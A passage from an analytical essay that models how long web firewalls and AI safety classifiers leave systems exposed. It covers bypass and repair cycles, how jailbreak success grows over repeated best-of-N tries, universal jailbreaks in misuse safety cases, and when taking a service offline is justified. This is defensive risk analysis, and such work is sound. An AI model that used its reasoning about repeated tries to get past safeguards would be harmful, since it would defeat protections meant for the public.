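In the middle row, halving the update time would remove about 7.5 hours of exposure, while halving the share of missed attacks would remove about 29 hours. When the fix is weeks away, a developer may do better to spend a few more hours improving the classifier. The calculation also assumes that retraining ends the exposure completely, which it may not.

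### Fixes and attacks are spread over time

People install a code fix at different times. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) estimates that for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the patches are in place within about 100 days. It models installation with an exponential curve, where 1 − e^(−t/144) is the share of machines patched after t days. The average wait is then 144 days, because a minority of machines wait much longer than 100. This average is the right value of T for calculating the total exposure of many machines.

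Even an exponential curve may understate the longest delays. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, examined more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were too common to fit an exponential curve. A few old flaws can therefore account for much of the total exposure, and an average taken over a short period can be badly wrong. Their data cover the time developers took to write fixes, so users' delays in installing them add to the exposure.

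The attack rate isn't steady either. Danger rises by orders of magnitude once somebody writes an attack tool, according to the 2001 essay on windows of exposure reposted by the mailing list Information Security News. Davidson says this happened for React2Shell about 30 hours after the announcement. If attacks began only at hour 30 in OWASP's example, the 48-hour fix would leave 18 hours of exposure, and the filter would cut that to nine. But the filter would lose its advantage if the fix were delayed past hour 66, instead of hour 95.8.

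Growth in attacks has a similar effect. If the number of attacks doubled every day, the break-even point would be about hour 67. The filter's early start removes hours of exposure when there are few attacks, while a delayed fix adds hours at the end, when attackers are most active.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which attackers attract more attackers for as long as a flaw stays open. In the model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare capacity for repairing them. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open longest collect so many attacks that the average is infinite.

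No real flaw attracts infinitely many attackers, and the same researchers also analyze a version in which attackers' interest fades. React2Shell falls between the two. CyberScoop reported that the security company GreyNoise had recorded more than 8.1 million attempted attacks. They peaked in the last weeks of December, then continued at 300,000 to 400,000 a day. A site still unpatched at Christmas probably faced more attacks per hour than on the first day after the announcement.

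### Bypasses and repairs

The share b also changes as attackers find bypasses and defenders close them. In the simplest model, the filter blocks everything until someone finds a bypass, then blocks nothing until defenders close it. If new bypasses appear at a rate λ while the filter holds, it holds for 1/λ on average. If each bypass takes an average time r to close, a full cycle lasts 1/λ + r, and the filter is open for r of that time:

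share of time open = r ÷ (1/λ + r) = λr/(1 + λr)

Mathematicians call this pattern an alternating renewal process. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) uses one to model computers that switch between secure and compromised states.

Suppose a filter holds for ten days on average before someone finds a bypass. If defenders close each bypass in two hours, the filter is open about 0.8% of the time, or roughly six hours in 30 days. If they take five days, it is open for ten days in 30. In the five-day case, a filter that also missed 10% of attacks while it held would let through about 40% overall.

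The formula assumes that nobody finds another bypass while one is open. If attackers keep searching and defenders work on every bypass at once, the share becomes 1 − e^(−λr). This raises the share from 33% to 39% in the slow case and makes no visible difference in the fast case.

A small team has to handle bypasses one at a time, so reports may have to wait. In the queueing model used by Cosandal and colleagues, the average time from report to repair is 1 divided by the difference between the repair rate and the arrival rate. A team that needs 30 minutes of work per bypass and receives a report every 40 minutes would take two hours on average to repair each one, with most of that time spent waiting. Part of the drop in Vercel's response time, from two hours to thirty minutes, may therefore have come from receiving fewer reports.

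Those response times give a rough idea of the exposure during Vercel's bounty, which lasted about a week. Twenty bypasses at 30 minutes each add up to 10 hours, or 6% of that time. At two hours each, they add up to 40 hours, or 24%. Both totals assume that no two bypasses overlapped and that attackers knew each one from the moment a researcher reported it. The real exposure could be lower, since attackers may never have found most of the bypasses, or higher than 40 hours if they found some before the researchers did.

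The time r should start when an attacker first has the bypass. If defenders need ten days to notice it and two hours to close it, halving the repair time saves one hour out of 242. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed total to divide between the discovery rate and the repair rate minimizes exposure by making the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. A company that already repairs bypasses in half an hour would probably gain more from better monitoring than from faster repairs.

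AI could speed up both attackers and defenders. If attackers found bypasses four times as fast and defenders closed them four times as fast, λr and the share of time a bypass is open would stay the same, but there would be about four times as many openings. Similarly, in Yun and colleagues' model of unpatched flaws, running everything four times as fast didn't change the typical number of open flaws but raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

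### A 1% success rate and 100 tries

Exposure measures the share of attacks that succeed, but a single attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better, and one whose account is banned after ten tries will do worse. Attempts against a WAF rule aren't independent either, because the rule normally gives the same result for the same request, so the attacker has to vary a blocked exploit.

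Language model output is usually partly random, so an unchanged request can succeed on a later try. But some requests succeed much more often than others. In an extreme case, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 1%, and trying one randomly chosen request 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modeled the cases in between. They assume that each request has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the average chance of at least one success is approximately:

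1 − C × N^(−α)

Here α and C depend on the shape of the distribution. A small α means many requests almost never succeed, so extra tries raise the chance of a success slowly. For one such distribution with an average success rate of 1% per try (α = 0.1, β = 9.9), the chance of at least one success is about 22% after 100 tries and 37% after 1,000. If every request had the same 1% rate, those chances would be 63% and more than 99.99%.

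The researchers used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was under two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini started with a lower success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. A developer who tests each attack only once could therefore prioritize the wrong one.

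The measured success rate of a jailbreak also depends on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to work 100% of the time when the test only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers.

An attacker who can recognize a useful answer, or who only needs to break into a server once, can ignore failed attempts. Someone who needs a long series of correct answers and can't check them needs a jailbreak that works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. This is useful for measuring reliability, but it would make a rare and dangerous filter failure look harmless.

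Rare failures matter more in a service with many users. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that developers can use the most dangerous queries in a small test to estimate such risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries.

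### When harm takes months

The exposure formula gives the same result for ten separate hours as for ten hours in a row. That is reasonable for React2Shell, where one request is enough for an attack, but less reasonable for a jailbreak used to get help with a long project.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates the second situation. At random times, novices begin trying to cause large-scale harm, and each attempt takes at least two weeks. Safeguards slow them down by making them spend time on jailbreaks. Then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards.

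In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the hypothetical developer's limit. The developer has promised to correct such problems within one month, so it has time to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access. The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the one-month period is arbitrary. They also say one month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

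Two assumptions are especially important. One is that the jailbreak's release doesn't change how many people attempt harm, whereas in Cosandal and colleagues' model, attackers attract others. The other is that a novice can use only a few answers a day. If someone could collect all the answers they needed in one sitting, a jailbreak that worked for half an hour might be enough, and the developer wouldn't get another chance to stop them during the months of work that followed.

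### Taking the service offline

A developer or website owner can also withdraw the service until a fix is ready. This stops exposure immediately, but it also stops all legitimate use. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 had both effects.

To compare withdrawal with a filter, let H be the harm from an hour of full exposure, V the value of an hour of normal use, and q the share of that use the filter wrongly blocks. An hour with the filter costs bH + qV, and an hour offline costs V. Withdrawal is better if:

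bH > (1 − q)V

If a filter misses 5% of attacks and blocks 1% of legitimate use, the harm would have to be about 20 times the value of the service to justify withdrawing it. If the filter missed half the attacks, twice the value would be enough. But nobody can estimate the harm well for a rare catastrophe, and attackers keep any answers they already have. Owners can sometimes switch off only the affected feature, which loses much less value than closing the whole service.

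### Which inputs are known

Most of these calculations depend on figures that companies don't publish or that nobody has measured:

| Input | Web application firewalls | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter (f) | Known for several major flaws | Known for a few updates, usually without the time before anyone noticed the attack |
| Share getting through (b) | Known for test payloads, a guess for skilled attackers | Known for benchmarks, a guess for attackers who adapt |
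| Time until the fix (T) | Release dates known, installation times vary widely | Release dates known, but a new model may not fix the jailbreak |
| Rate of new bypasses (λ) | One well-documented bounty with very high rewards | Expert hours per jailbreak, but not how many people are searching |
| Time to close a bypass (r) | Known for one company, counted from the report | Mostly unpublished |
| Attack rate | Partial counts from sensors and firewalls | Mostly in companies' private logs |

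The exposure estimates for classifiers are therefore weaker than those for WAFs, especially in the long run, when T may have no definite value. Companies could fill one gap with fairly little effort by searching their stored traffic for earlier uses of a bypass once they discover it, and publishing the date of the first one. Anthropic's 30-day logs would allow this for recent jailbreaks of Fable, but would miss any use more than 30 days old.
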